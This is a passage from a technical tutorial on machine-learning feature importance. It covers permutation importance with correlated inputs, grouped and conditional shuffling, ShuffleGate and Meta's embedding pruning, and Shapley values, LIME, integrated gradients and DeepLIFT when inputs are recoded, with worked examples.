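
f(x) = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂.

The model predicts perfectly. As Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, show, the permutation importance of a perfect model under squared error is the mean squared change in its predictions. If x′ is the shuffled value, shuffling x₁ alone changes the prediction by 0.5(x′ − x₁), so the importance is

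0.25 · E[(x′ − x₁)²] = 0.25 · 2 = 0.5.

The calculation for x₂ is the same. If the analyst shuffles both columns in the same order, they remain copies of each other and the prediction changes by x′ − x₁. The importance of the pair is then 2, which is four times the score of either column and twice the sum of the two scores.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
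| Conditional permutation | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| LOCO | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Conditional permutation gives each column a score of zero because each determines the other, so the only possible replacement value is the original one. LOCO also gives each a score of zero because a model retrained without one column can use the remaining copy. If both columns are removed, the best prediction is the mean, which has an error of 1.

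The scores of 0.5 also depend on how training divided the weight between x₁ and x₂. The model 3x₁ − 2x₂ makes the same predictions on the real data, but its permutation scores are 2 · 9 = 18 for x₁ and 2 · 4 = 8 for x₂. Shuffling the pair together still gives a score of 2. With ten copies and equal weights, each copy would score 0.02, and all ten shuffled together would score 2.

Real data can come close to this. In scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a random forest classifies 97% of breast tumours in a test set correctly. Yet shuffling any one of the measurements in the training data lowers accuracy by at most 0.012, which would suggest that none of them matters. The documentation of ELI5, a Python library for inspecting models, warns that an analyst who drops all inputs whose importance is below some threshold may drop a whole set of correlated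 inputs, however useful they are together.

### Shuffling inputs in groups

The remedy is to treat the related columns as one input:

importance of group G = E[L(Y, f(X̃_G, X₋G))] − E[L(Y, f(X))],

where X̃_G contains the group's columns after a single common shuffle. The common order is essential. With separate orders, the two copies in the example would give 1.5 instead of 2, because averaging two unrelated values reduces their variance.

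The single scores are not enough to calculate the group's score. For two inputs in a linear model it is

2 · [β₁² · Var(x₁) + β₂² · Var(x₂) + 2 · β₁ · β₂ · Cov(x₁, x₂)],

and the covariance term appears in neither of the single scores. When positively correlated inputs have weights with the same sign, the group's score exceeds the sum. When the signs differ, it falls short. In Ewald and colleagues' example of a model that predicts x₁ − x₂ from identical columns, each column has a permutation importance of 2, but the pair has a score of zero, which is correct because the columns do nothing.

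*Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping* (2023) rejects three common shortcuts. The sum of the single scores favours large groups, the average hides a group in which only a few members matter, and the maximum treats the best member as if it were the whole group. For the two copies, these shortcuts give 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The refitting method also has a group version, leave-one-group-out, for which *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) gives the formula

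LOGO(G) = E[L(Y, f₋G(X₋G))] − E[L(Y, f(X))].

The groups are obvious for encoded coordinates, since all six numbers for occupation belong together. Grouping the raw inputs takes more judgement. An analyst might put age and the job description together because both indicate experience, or cluster the columns by their correlations. The scikit-learn example clusters the tumour measurements, keeps one from each cluster and trains a new forest, which is still 97% accurate. This gives readable scores for the smaller model, whereas shuffling a group gives scores for the original one. Neither method divides a group's score among its members, but Shapley values, which the next section covers, do.

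### Impossible examples

Shuffling a correlated input creates combinations that do not occur in real data. Shuffling age in the income model can produce a 19-year-old with "twenty years of experience". Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status and, after shuffling, has to make predictions for pregnant men. The permutation score then partly depends on how the model behaves where it had no training data.

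Hooker and Mentch examined this with a random forest trained on 200 points. The outcome was x₁ plus a little noise. A second input, x₂, had no effect on the outcome but had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Within the data, the forest's predictions depended mainly on x₁. Shuffling x₂ moved many points to combinations with little or no data, such as a low x₁ with a high x₂. There, some trees based their predictions on training points with low values of both inputs, and others on points with high values of both. The forest's predictions therefore changed with x₂, which got an importance score despite having no effect on the outcome. With neural networks, the problem was instead that predictions away from the data varied widely from one trained network to the next.

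In a larger simulation, ten inputs had known weights, and the first two, each with a weight of 1, had a correlation of 0.9. Random forests and neural networks ranked these two above three other inputs with the same weight, and often above one with a weight of 1.2. Linear regressions ranked the inputs correctly because a straight line extends correctly beyond the data. When Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the simulation, only the forests inflated the two scores, so the effect in neural networks seems to depend on how they are trained.

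Correlated inputs can lower a permutation score if the model spreads its reliance over several of them. They can also raise the score if shuffling creates impossible examples for which the model makes extreme predictions.

Borgonovo and colleagues studied a linear regression with interaction terms that explained 92% of the test variance in a dataset of Boston house values. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised its squared error by about 220. The variance of the house values is only 84, so the model with the shuffled input did much worse than predicting the average for every house. Interaction terms multiply inputs, so an impossible combination of values created by shuffling can produce a very large prediction.

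Borgonovo and colleagues then repeated the calculation with a restricted shuffle. Their method has four steps:

1. Convert every input to a normal distribution by matching ranks.
2. Predict the chosen input from the others.
3. Shuffle only the prediction errors and add them back.
4. Convert the result to the original scale.

All new values stay within the range of the data. If the dependence between the inputs follows a normal distribution after step 1, the new rows have exactly the same distribution as the old ones. The importance of the zoning variable fell from about 220 to 0.72. Property tax and access to highways became the most important inputs, as they were for a neural network trained on the same data.

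### What conditional sampling costs

Every conditional method needs a second model to describe the input given all the others. Burk and colleagues compare the main options. Assuming a normal distribution is fast but works only for numbers. Conditional inference trees can also handle categories. Adversarial random forests, which learn the joint distribution of a whole table, make few assumptions but take more time and memory. In an example with penguins, such a forest replaced body masses of 3,750, 4,200 and 4,650 grams with 4,298, 3,850 and 3,989, based on each bird's bill, island and other attributes.

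The choice of sampler can matter as much as the choice of method. For the zoning variable in the Boston data, Borgonovo and colleagues obtained 0.72 from shuffled prediction errors but 54 from knockoffs, although both methods used the same conversion to a normal distribution. An analyst who saw only the second number would have considered the variable very important.

Refitting the model avoids impossible examples without needing a sampler. Hooker and Mentch also recommend a variant that shuffles the column and then trains a new model on the shuffled data, which keeps the number of columns the same. On hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation but quite low under this method. Both rankings could be right, because the forest may well use temperature even though the season and other inputs could replace it.

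Conditional scores avoid impossible examples by measuring only the information unique to an input. The main objection to them is that an input with a good substitute scores near zero even if the model relies on it heavily, which can be seriously misleading in an audit of a fitted model. For example, if a lender's model uses postcode, and income and house value largely determine the postcode, then postcode would get a low conditional score. Shuffling related inputs as a group is often a better compromise, since it keeps them consistent with each other and still measures what the model uses. However, it may still create impossible examples if the group is correlated with inputs outside it.

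### Deleting and masking words

Swapping whole job descriptions between people leaves each text intact. If each word is a raw input, there is no column to shuffle, so analysts usually delete the word or replace it with a placeholder. Hooker and Mentch's argument about correlated columns also applies to words, because the words in a sentence depend on one another at least as strongly as the columns of most tables do.

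Removing "team" from "Responsible for a team of nine" leaves "Responsible for a of nine", and a language model's training data may contain few sentences like that. The change in predicted income therefore combines the loss of the word's meaning with the effect of the broken grammar on the encoder. A placeholder marks the gap more clearly, but if the income model's training data had no placeholders, there is no reason to expect the head to handle the resulting vectors sensibly. Some encoders were pretrained on text with placeholders, which may reduce this problem but does not remove it.

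Different words in a text can also carry the same information. In "senior engineer with twenty years of experience", deleting either "senior" or the last five words may leave the prediction almost unchanged, as with the two copies. Deleting both would show that seniority matters. Interactions between words make single deletions misleading too. In the earlier toy encoder, deleting "manager" from "assistant manager" lowers predicted income by $4,000, deleting "assistant" raises it by $14,000, and deleting both lowers it by $6,000. No sum or average of the first two changes describes what the phrase contributes.

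The conditional approach would use a second language model to generate words that fit the gap. This produces natural sentences, but the best replacements for "team" are words like "group" and "staff", which mean nearly the same thing. A word that is predictable from its context will therefore get a low score, even if it strongly affects the prediction. Deleting or replacing whole phrases is usually easier to defend, for the same reason that related columns should be grouped.

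### Learning the scores during training

Even plain shuffling takes a lot of computation in recommender systems, because they have many inputs and testing one at a time requires a separate pass over the data for each. *ShuffleGate*, mainly from engineers at the Chinese video platform Bilibili, tests all the inputs at once by shuffling them during training.

For each categorical input, the method takes the embedding z of the actual category and the embedding z̃ of a category from another example in the same batch. It mixes the two:

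z* = g · z + (1 − g) · z̃.

The gate g is a learned number between 0 and 1. At 1 the model receives the real input, and at 0 it receives only a shuffled one. Training treats z̃ as a constant, so the embeddings do not adapt to the noise. The objective is

prediction loss + α · (average of all gates),

where α is the price of keeping gates open. If shuffling an input does little harm, closing its gate saves more than it costs.

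The gates are related to permutation importance. Suppose the head is a fixed least-squares regression, all the other gates are open, and the input's permutation importance is P. Mixing raises the squared error by (1 − g)² · P. With a charge of a for a fully open gate, which is α divided by the number of gates, the total is lowest at

g = 1 − a / (2P) if P is greater than a/2, and at g = 0 otherwise.

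A gate of 0.5 then means that P equals a, and an input with ten times that importance has a gate of 0.95. The paper argues that an input's gate reaches 1 when shuffling that input raises the loss by more than the penalty, but under this formula it can stay below 1. In practice the gates still separate the inputs well. On MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings, the gates were 0.995 for the film's title, 0.941 for the user's identity, 0.757 for the genre and close to zero for the other six inputs.

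The model continues to learn while the gates close, so it can shift its reliance from one input to another. The film's identification number got a gate below one millionth because the title already identifies the film. The low gate does not mean that the film's identity is irrelevant. With two identical inputs, the training objective is lowest when one gate is open and the other is closed, and chance may decide which. A gate is therefore closer to a LOCO score than to the permutation importance of a finished model.

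The tests compared how well models predict using only the highest-ranked quarter of their inputs. The measure is AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. SHARK is an earlier permutation-based method.

| Dataset | Inputs | AUC, all inputs | AUC, a quarter chosen by ShuffleGate | AUC, a quarter chosen by SHARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo (advertising) | 39 | 0.801 | 0.784 | 0.772 |
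| Avazu (advertising) | 23 | 0.788 | 0.772 | 0.772 |
| AliCCP (shopping) | 23 | 0.660 | 0.649 | 0.646 |
| MovieLens (films) | 9 | 0.795 | 0.808 | 0.808 |

The gain in accuracy over SHARK is clear only on Criteo. The gain in speed is larger, as scoring Criteo's 39 inputs took 501 seconds instead of 7,492. On MovieLens, removing most inputs improved the predictions, mainly because the timestamp made them worse. Adding it to the best three inputs lowered AUC from 0.811 to 0.794.

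Bilibili also used the method in production. In one ranking service, engineers removed more than 60% of the inputs, which made predictions over 20% faster. Over six months, measures such as the click rate stayed within 0.1% of the original model's.

*ShuffleGate* can also put a gate on each embedding dimension, or on each of the 270 million entries in Criteo's tables. These gates score encoded coordinates, so they can show which ones engineers may delete but not which raw inputs matter. Only the version that shuffles categories before the lookup scores raw inputs.

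### Pruning at Meta

Khazane and colleagues tested whether permutation scores can guide the pruning of embedding tables. Pruning during training saves memory by making rarely used categories share a single row. The usual rule prunes the largest tables most. They instead shuffled each categorical input within batches, measured the change in loss, and pruned more from the tables of less important inputs. The pruning rate decreases with the logarithm of the score. If scores range from 0.00001 to 0.1 and pruning rates from 10% to 50%, a table with a score of 0.01 has a pruning rate of 20%.

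They tried this on three of Meta's recommendation models. The table shows the total memory saved and the change in loss compared with an unpruned model. A negative change in loss is an improvement.

| Categorical inputs | Size of tables | Memory saved, by importance | Memory saved, by size | Change in loss, by importance | Change in loss, by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 555 | 390 GB | 28.4% | 25% | +1.4% | +2.2% |
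| 1,012 | 1.1 TB | 32% | 28% | −0.059% | −0.039% |
| 423 | 80 GB | 35.0% | 32.3% | +0.017% | +0.025% |

Importance-based pruning saved more memory and gave a lower loss in all three models. Khazane and colleagues treat a 0.02% difference in loss as significant. By that standard, the advantage is large in the first model, borderline in the second and not significant in the third. On a public version of the task with Criteo data, importance-based pruning was clearly better after 200 batches with half the memory removed, but the two rules were equally accurate after 1,000 batches with 80% removed.

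Computing the scores added 4% to 11% to training time. For one model that the company retrains often, the memory savings let engineers use 80 processors instead of 112, which saved more computation than the scoring added.

Pruning scores are also useful only if they stay valid until the next training run. Over one month, the rank correlation of the scores for the top 100 inputs was between 0.85 and 0.92, and fewer than 12% of those inputs changed. Over two months, the correlation fell to between 0.67 and 0.81. These figures come from Shapley sampling, not shuffling, so they are only indirect evidence that permutation scores are stable. In the one model that Khazane and colleagues pruned with both kinds of score, shuffling gave better predictions and varied less between runs.

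These results are good evidence for using permutation scores to decide where to prune. The ranking only has to be roughly right for this purpose, and serious mistakes show up in the loss after pruning. Pruning also removes only part of each table, which limits the damage when two correlated inputs both have low scores.

A permutation score is an average over many people, so the results do not show that the scores explain single predictions. Suppose that 1% of the people in the income data hold a rare professional licence, which adds $50,000 to their predicted income. Shuffling the licence column changes the entry for about 2% of people, so it raises the average error by at most $990. Occupation, with a score of $3,000, ranks far higher, but the licence may still be the main reason for the prediction for someone who holds it.

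## Shapley values and LIME when inputs have been recoded

The Shapley value scores the inputs for one person at a time, so it can show the effect of the professional licence that only 1% of people hold. If the licence adds $50,000 to the prediction regardless of the other inputs, its average effect across everyone is $500. Its Shapley value is the difference from that average, which is $49,500 for a holder and −$500 for everyone else.

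### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. To explain a prediction, analysts treat the inputs as the players. Let v(S) be the expected output of the model when only the inputs in the set S are known for the person in question. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

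where the sum runs over all sets S without input i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The weights correspond to a simple procedure. Suppose the inputs become known one at a time in a random order. Then φᵢ is the average change in the expected output at the moment when input i becomes known. With two inputs there are only two orders, so

φ₁ = ½ · [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ · [v({1, 2}) − v({2})].

In every order, the changes add up to the person's prediction minus the average prediction, so the Shapley values also add up to this difference, f(x) − E[f(X)].

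An input can get a nonzero Shapley value even when it has no effect on the prediction being explained. Suppose a model predicts income from schooling for employees and from hours worked for the self-employed. Changing an employee's hours does not change the prediction. But Shapley values average over all orders in which the inputs can become known, and in half of them the hours come before the employment status, when they can still affect the expected prediction. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2022), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, prove this for a model with such a switch and conclude that Shapley values are not truly local.

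Calculating Shapley values exactly requires v for all 2ⁿ subsets of the n inputs. The income model has 8 subsets for its three raw inputs but about 137 billion for its 37 encoded coordinates. KernelSHAP, a method that works with any model, therefore evaluates a sample of the subsets and estimates the values with a weighted regression.

### Marginal and conditional background data

The definition of v(S) leaves open what to do with the inputs outside S. The two usual choices are

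marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X₋S)]
conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

The marginal version fills in the unknown inputs from background data, regardless of the known inputs. The conditional version draws them only from people who share the known values. Chen and colleagues call the marginal scores "true to the model" and the conditional scores "true to the data".

For a linear model with coefficients cᵢ, the marginal Shapley value is cᵢ · (xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), and the conditional value is the same if the inputs are independent. If the inputs are correlated, the two can differ a lot. For example, suppose a model adds $2,000 for each year of schooling and ignores age. Age and schooling are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, and the person is one standard deviation above average in both, which is three years for schooling.

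| Version | Age | Schooling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | $0 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Conditional | $1,500 | $4,500 | $6,000 |

When age is known first, expected schooling rises by 1.5 years and the expected prediction rises by $3,000. Age comes first in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is $1,500, although the model does not use it.

As with permutation importance, the marginal version creates impossible examples, and the conditional version needs an estimate of how the inputs depend on each other. TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for tree models, has a version that takes this estimate from the trees. When a tree splits on an unknown input, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by their numbers of training examples. Amoukou and colleagues tested it on a random forest with five inputs, where every pair had a correlation of 0.7. Its relative errors added up to 3.31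 on average, compared with 0.90 for their own estimator.

*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (2023) shows that this version of TreeSHAP can rank the inputs differently for two trees that compute exactly the same function, because the trees split in a different order. The scores therefore partly reflect how the tree is built, as split gain does. The SHAP library's default for trees uses marginal background data and does not have this problem.

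### How LIME works

LIME explains a prediction with a linear regression that only has to be accurate near one person. It generates many altered versions z₁, z₂, … of the person's row, 5,000 in Patel's study, and runs them all through the model. It then chooses the intercept b and the weights w to minimise

Σ π(zₖ) · (f(zₖ) − b − w₁zₖ₁ − w₂zₖ₂ − …)²,

where π gives more influence to rows that are close to the original. The weights w are the explanation.

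A LIME score for a numerical input is a local slope. In Patel's study, this slope was the change in the predicted probability of a high income per standard deviation of the input. For a categorical input, the score compared having the person's own category with having any other. The scores don't have to sum to a particular total, because the intercept makes up the difference.

LIME can also add its own encoder. By default, the Python library cuts every numerical input into quartiles and fits the regression to the quartiles instead of the values. Patel turned this off for the main experiment because it would have binned age in the unbinned condition too. With the default on, the regression's median R² near the explained person rose from 0.545 to about 0.62, but the score for age then described an age group instead of a year of age.

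### Recoding that leaves Shapley values unchanged

Suppose each raw input xᵢ has its own invertible encoder, uᵢ = Tᵢ(xᵢ), and g is the same model written in terms of the codes, so that g(u) = f(x). Amoukou and colleagues prove that the conditional Shapley values are then the same in both versions:

φᵢ(f) = φᵢ(g).

If age has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 12, knowing that someone is 46 is the same as knowing that their standardised age is 0.5. Standardising age therefore leaves every v(S) unchanged, and the Shapley values also stay the same because they depend only on v(S).

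One input can be encoded as several numbers, provided that the calculation treats them together as one player. A further proof covers a category and its 0/1 columns. The same reasoning applies to the six-dimensional occupation embedding, however its axes are rotated, if no two occupations share a vector. Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021) state in *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, an earlier version of the work, that their analysis also covers marginal values.

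The theorem compares two descriptions of one fitted model. Retraining on recoded data usually produces a different function, which may well have different Shapley values.

LIME does not guarantee the same explanation after an input is recoded. A relationship that is a straight line in years of experience is a curve in the logarithm of experience, so LIME's linear regression fits it differently. Recoding also changes which altered rows count as close to the row being explained.

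### Adding up one-hot columns

When a model uses one-hot columns, software that explains only the head returns a Shapley value for each column. Analysts often add these up to get one value for the categorical variable, as *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* does for race. Amoukou and colleagues show that this sum is generally wrong, and that the Shapley values of the other inputs change as well.

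A small example is enough to see this. Let X be a fair coin with the values 0 and 1, and let Z be a category with three equally common levels, a, b and c, independent of X. The model is

f = X if Z = a, and f = 0 otherwise.

The person to explain has X = 1 and Z = a, so the prediction is 1. The average prediction is 1/6, which leaves 5/6 to divide. If only X is known, the expected output is 1/3. If only Z is known, it is 1/2. With Z as one player, the formula for two inputs gives

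φ_X = ½ · (1/3 − 1/6) + ½ · (1 − 1/2) = 1/3
φ_Z = ½ · (1/2 − 1/6) + ½ · (1 − 1/3) = 1/2.

Now replace Z by three one-hot columns, each a player of its own. There are four players and 24 orders. How much X adds depends on what the earlier columns have revealed about Z:

| Information about Z when X becomes known | X adds | Share of orders, Z as one player | Share of orders, three columns |
|---|---|---|---|
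| None | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Z is not b, or Z is not c | 1/4 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Z is a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 7/12 |

With three columns, the value of X is therefore

¼ · 1/6 + 1/6 · ¼ + 7/12 · ½ = 3/8.

With the same model and data, the columns for a, b and c get 19/72, 7/72 and 7/72, a total of 11/24 instead of the 1/2 that Z gets as one player. X's share rises because splitting Z into several players makes it more likely that Z is already known when X is added.

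The error also depends on whether the coding drops a column, and on which one:

| Coding of Z | Value of X | Total for Z |
|---|---|---|
| One player | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| Three one-hot columns | 0.375 | 0.458 |
| Two columns, without b or without c | 0.347 | 0.486 |
| Two columns, without a | 0.306 | 0.528 |

The totals for Z fall on both sides of the correct value, so no fixed correction factor would repair the sum.

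Amoukou and colleagues found larger errors in a simulation with three numerical inputs whose coefficients depended on a category with three levels. For one example, the sign of the category's Shapley value depended on the coding. The errors were large for almost all of 1,000 new examples, and dropping a column made them much larger.

They also trained a random forest on four categorical inputs from US census data (marital status, type of employer, race and education) and explained its predictions for 5,000 people. Summing the Shapley values of each input's encoded columns, instead of treating those columns as one player, changed the ranking of the four inputs in 10% of cases. For one person, education looked important when the values were summed but unimportant when its columns were treated as one player. A 10% rate is not negligible with only four inputs to rank, but it could differ in other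 data.

The sum may also have affected the finding that merging categories of race lowers the attribution to race. Merging leaves fewer one-hot columns to add up, which alone can change the total.

### Joint players and Owen values

The simplest remedy is to treat all the columns that encode one raw input as a single player. In the conditional version, these columns become known together. In the marginal version, they all come from the person or all come from the same background row. This gives the correct 1/3 and 1/2 in the example. It also reduces the number of sets in Patel's census data from about 8 × 10³¹ sets of encoded columns to 4,096 sets of raw columns.

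Some analysts also want a score for each column, for instance to see which occupations matter. For the marginal version, *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* proves that Owen values provide such scores and add up to the right total. The Owen value of column i is

Owᵢ = Σ Σ [|R|! · (m − |R| − 1)! / m!] · [|K|! · (s − |K| − 1)! / s!] · (v(Q ∪ K ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ K)),

where m is the number of raw inputs and s the number of columns that belong to the same raw input as i. R runs over all sets of other raw inputs, Q contains all of their columns, and K runs over all sets of the remaining columns in i's own group. The formula applies the Shapley weights twice, once to the raw inputs and once within the group. This is the same as averaging only over the orders in which the columns of each raw input follow one another without interruption.

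The marginal version can also give the model a row with two levels at once. This happens when the column for a comes from the person and the others come from a background row with Z = b. The model's output for this impossible row then affects the scores. Two versions of the example model can agree for every real person but differ on impossible rows. Version 1 multiplies X by the column for a and ignores the other two columns. Version 2 does the same but returns 0 whenever more than one column is 1.

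| Model and method | X | Column a | Column b | Column c | Columns together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Shapley | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Version 2, Shapley | 5/18 | 5/18 | 5/36 | 5/36 | 5/9 |
| Version 1, Owen | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Version 2, Owen | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

The sum of ordinary Shapley values happens to be correct for version 1 but is wrong for version 2. Owen values give the correct scores for X and Z in both versions. But they divide the 1/2 among the columns differently in each, so the scores of individual columns still depend on how the model handles rows that cannot occur.

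### Two experiments on binning age

Binning is one of the most common ways to recode a numerical input, and two studies seem to disagree about how much it affects explanations.

*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* compares SHAP values from an XGBoost model trained on exact ages with those from models trained on binned ages, using census data on 46,144 people in Virginia. The bins were either equally wide or held equal numbers of people, and each version had its own model. With 5 or 10 bins, age moved by up to 20 positions in the importance ranking for some people. Where it had ranked first, it often fell by three to five positions. On average, age became more important as the number of bins grew, as expected, since more bins preserve more information. The paper also shows that someone can make a protected attribute look unimportant by choosing the bins deliberately.

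Patel trained a random forest on exact ages. Without retraining it, Patel then replaced each input age with the midpoint of its bin and used KernelSHAP and LIME to explain the predictions for the same 120 people. Both methods use random sampling, so their scores vary slightly between runs even on identical inputs. Patel measured this noise by repeating the explanations without binning. The table shows the median change in the age score divided by the noise.

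| Bins | SHAP, change / noise | LIME, change / noise | People whose predicted class changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equally wide | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5, equally wide | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% |
| 10, equally wide | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |
| 3, equally full | 17.0 | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| 5, equally full | 9.9 | 1.0 | 3.3% |
| 10, equally full | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |

The SHAP score for age changed by more than the noise in all six conditions, but the LIME score did so in only two. Binning may still have affected LIME in the other four. Patel used the same random draws with and without binning but different draws to measure the noise, so a real effect could be smaller than the difference between two ordinary runs.

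The rankings hardly changed. The median rank correlation between the scores with and without binning was at least 0.979 for both methods, and the top three inputs typically stayed the same. However, with SHAP and three equal-width bins, age moved by at least one position for 80% of people. Someone who reads only the top few inputs would rarely notice the binning, but someone comparing the sizes of the age and occupation scores might.

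Several differences in design could explain why age moved so much further in the Virginia data:

- **Retraining.** A new model can rely less on binned age and more on other inputs that are related to age. When Patel trained a second forest on binned ages and explained it for 60 people, the age score changed by 2.0% of the total attribution, about twice as much as in the unchanged forest with five bins.
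- **The length of the ranking.** The Virginia data has only eight raw inputs, so a shift of 20 positions is possible only if the ranking counts one-hot columns separately. Many of these columns probably have scores close to zero, where a small change can move an input past a dozen others. Patel ranked 12 raw inputs.
- **Extremes and medians.** The 20 positions are the largest shift among many people, while Patel's figures describe the typical person.
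- **Noise.** The Virginia study did not compare its shifts with repeated runs. Hwang and colleagues later explained the same predictions several times, with a new sample of 100 background people each time. On a credit dataset with a neural network, two runs disagreed about the most important input in 43% of comparisons.

The two studies also used different models and populations, so the available evidence cannot show how much each difference contributes. Retraining and the length of the ranking seem most likely to matter.

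### Why binning does not contradict the invariance result

The invariance result requires an invertible recoding, and binning is not invertible. Suppose a model adds $400 for each year of age, and the ages 30, 40, 50 and 60 are equally common. The mean age is 45, so the marginal Shapley value of age for a 40-year-old is 400 · (40 − 45) = −$2,000. Recording age in months does not change this value if the coefficient is rescaled to match. But if each age is replaced by the midpoint of one of two bins, 35 or 55, the value becomes 400 · (35 − 45) = −$4,000. A 30-year-old's value changes from −$6,000 to the same −$4,000, because both people now have an input of 35.

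For KernelSHAP, Patel proves a useful identity. Let q be the function that replaces an age with its bin midpoint, and let B be the background data. Then

SHAP(f after q, x, B) = SHAP(f, q(x), q(B)).

Explaining the model with binning gives the same result as explaining the original model after replacing the person's age and the background people's ages with their bin midpoints. This is because binning affects only the age column, so KernelSHAP can combine the person's row with a background row before or after binning and get the same row. The change in the SHAP score therefore reflects a real change in the forest's input.

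The identity does not hold for LIME, which alters the exact ages and then fits a straight line to a function that rises in steps. If the altered ages cover several bins, the line averages over the steps, so the slope may hardly change. LIME's intercept can also absorb a change in the prediction, whereas SHAP has to distribute it among the inputs. The results are consistent with this: the rank correlation between the change in the age score and the change in the prediction was 0.42 to 0.76 for SHAP, but only about 0.1 for LIME. Patel's experiment could not separate these explanations from LIME's greater noise, so LIME's smaller response is not a reason to trust it more.

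### Running SHAP on the whole pipeline

The most direct way to get Shapley values for raw inputs is to give SHAP the whole pipeline f instead of the head g. The explainer then mixes rows of the raw table, and the pipeline encodes each mixed row before predicting. Patel did this for the census data and so did not have to add up the scores of one-hot columns. With LIME, the analyst also has to declare which columns are categorical, so that LIME replaces one occupation with another instead of treating the category codes as quantities.

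The background data must also consist of rows that the encoder can handle. A common shortcut is to summarise the background data by the centres of a few clusters. But the average of two occupation codes may be 3.5, which is not an occupation, and Patel's one-hot encoder would turn it into a person with no occupation. Patel used 40 real training rows instead. Hwang and colleagues found that cluster centres made repeated runs agree more closely, but on the credit data the resulting scores were roughly three to eight times as far from the full-background scores as those from random samples were.

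The main disadvantage of KernelSHAP is that it is slow. Patel needed roughly 2.5 seconds to explain a single prediction, using 1,500 sets of inputs and 40 background rows for each set. TreeSHAP explained 1,000 predictions in about three seconds in Amoukou and colleagues' test on census data, but it works on the columns that the trees split on, so it cannot give a score for a raw occupation when the forest uses one-hot columns.

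A slow text encoder need not make the calculation much slower. With three raw inputs and 100 background people, an exact calculation for the income model uses 701 mixed rows but at most 101 different job descriptions. As with shuffling, the analyst can encode each description once and reuse the result, unless the encoder takes the whole row as text.

The job description then gets one score for the whole text. If each word of a 20-word description were a player, along with age and occupation, there would be more than four million sets of players, and the language model would have to encode a new text for most of them. Sampling reduces the number of sets to evaluate, but methods that carry attributions back through the encoder usually need far fewer runs.

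## Carrying attributions back through each stage

Methods that work backwards from the prediction first divide it among the inputs of the last stage. They then divide each share among the inputs of the previous stage, and continue until they reach the raw inputs or get as close to them as the method allows.

### Gradients and the chain rule

A function of two inputs is enough to compare the main methods:

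f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)².

The input to explain is (2, 1), where the output is 4. The baseline is (0, 0), where the output is 0, so there are 4 units to divide. Like a small neural network, the function works in stages:

| Stage | Value at the baseline | Value at the input | Derivative at the input | Change in output / change in input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = x₁ + x₂ − 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 for x₁, 1 for x₂ | 1 for x₁, 1 for x₂ |
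| r = max(0, s) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| f = r² | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of successive stages. If the encoder has several outputs zⱼ, it adds up the products over all of them:

∂f/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ ∂g/∂zⱼ · ∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ.

For a linear head this is J(x)ᵀw, the Jacobian formula from the discussion of non-linear encoders. In the example, both derivatives are 4 · 1 · 1 = 4. Gradient times input, the simplest attribution method, multiplies each derivative by the input's value, which gives scores of 8 and 4. Their total of 12 is three times the output because the method applies the slope at (2, 1) to the whole distance from zero, although the function is flat until the inputs add up to 1 and steepens only after that.

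A gradient can also understate an input's importance. The function min(1, x₁ + x₂) equals 1 at (1, 1), but both derivatives there are zero. Setting either input alone to zero also leaves the output at 1. The same problem arose with "senior" and "twenty years of experience", where either phrase is enough for a high prediction. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) call this saturation in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*.

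### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging the derivative along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

In the example, the line consists of the points (2α, α), where s = 3α − 1. The derivative is zero until α reaches 1/3 and equals 2(3α − 1) after that, so its average is 4/3. The scores are 2 · 4/3 = 8/3 for x₁ and 1 · 4/3 = 4/3 for x₂. In the saturated example, each input gets 1/2.

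Integrated gradients add up to f(x) − f(x′) if the function has no jumps. Software replaces the integral with an average over a limited number of points, so the total is approximate. With 10 evenly spaced points (α = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1), the scores in the example add up to 4.62, and with 100 points they add up to 4.06. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of f(x) − f(x′), although a translation network needed up to 1,000. They recommend comparing the total with f(x) − f(x′) and adding points if the two differ.

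### The rescale rule

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, needs only one backward pass. It replaces each derivative with a multiplier, the change in a stage's output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the baseline. For a weighted sum, the multipliers are the weights. For a function of a single number, such as max(0, s), the rescale rule sets

m = (output at x − output at x′) / (input at x − input at x′).

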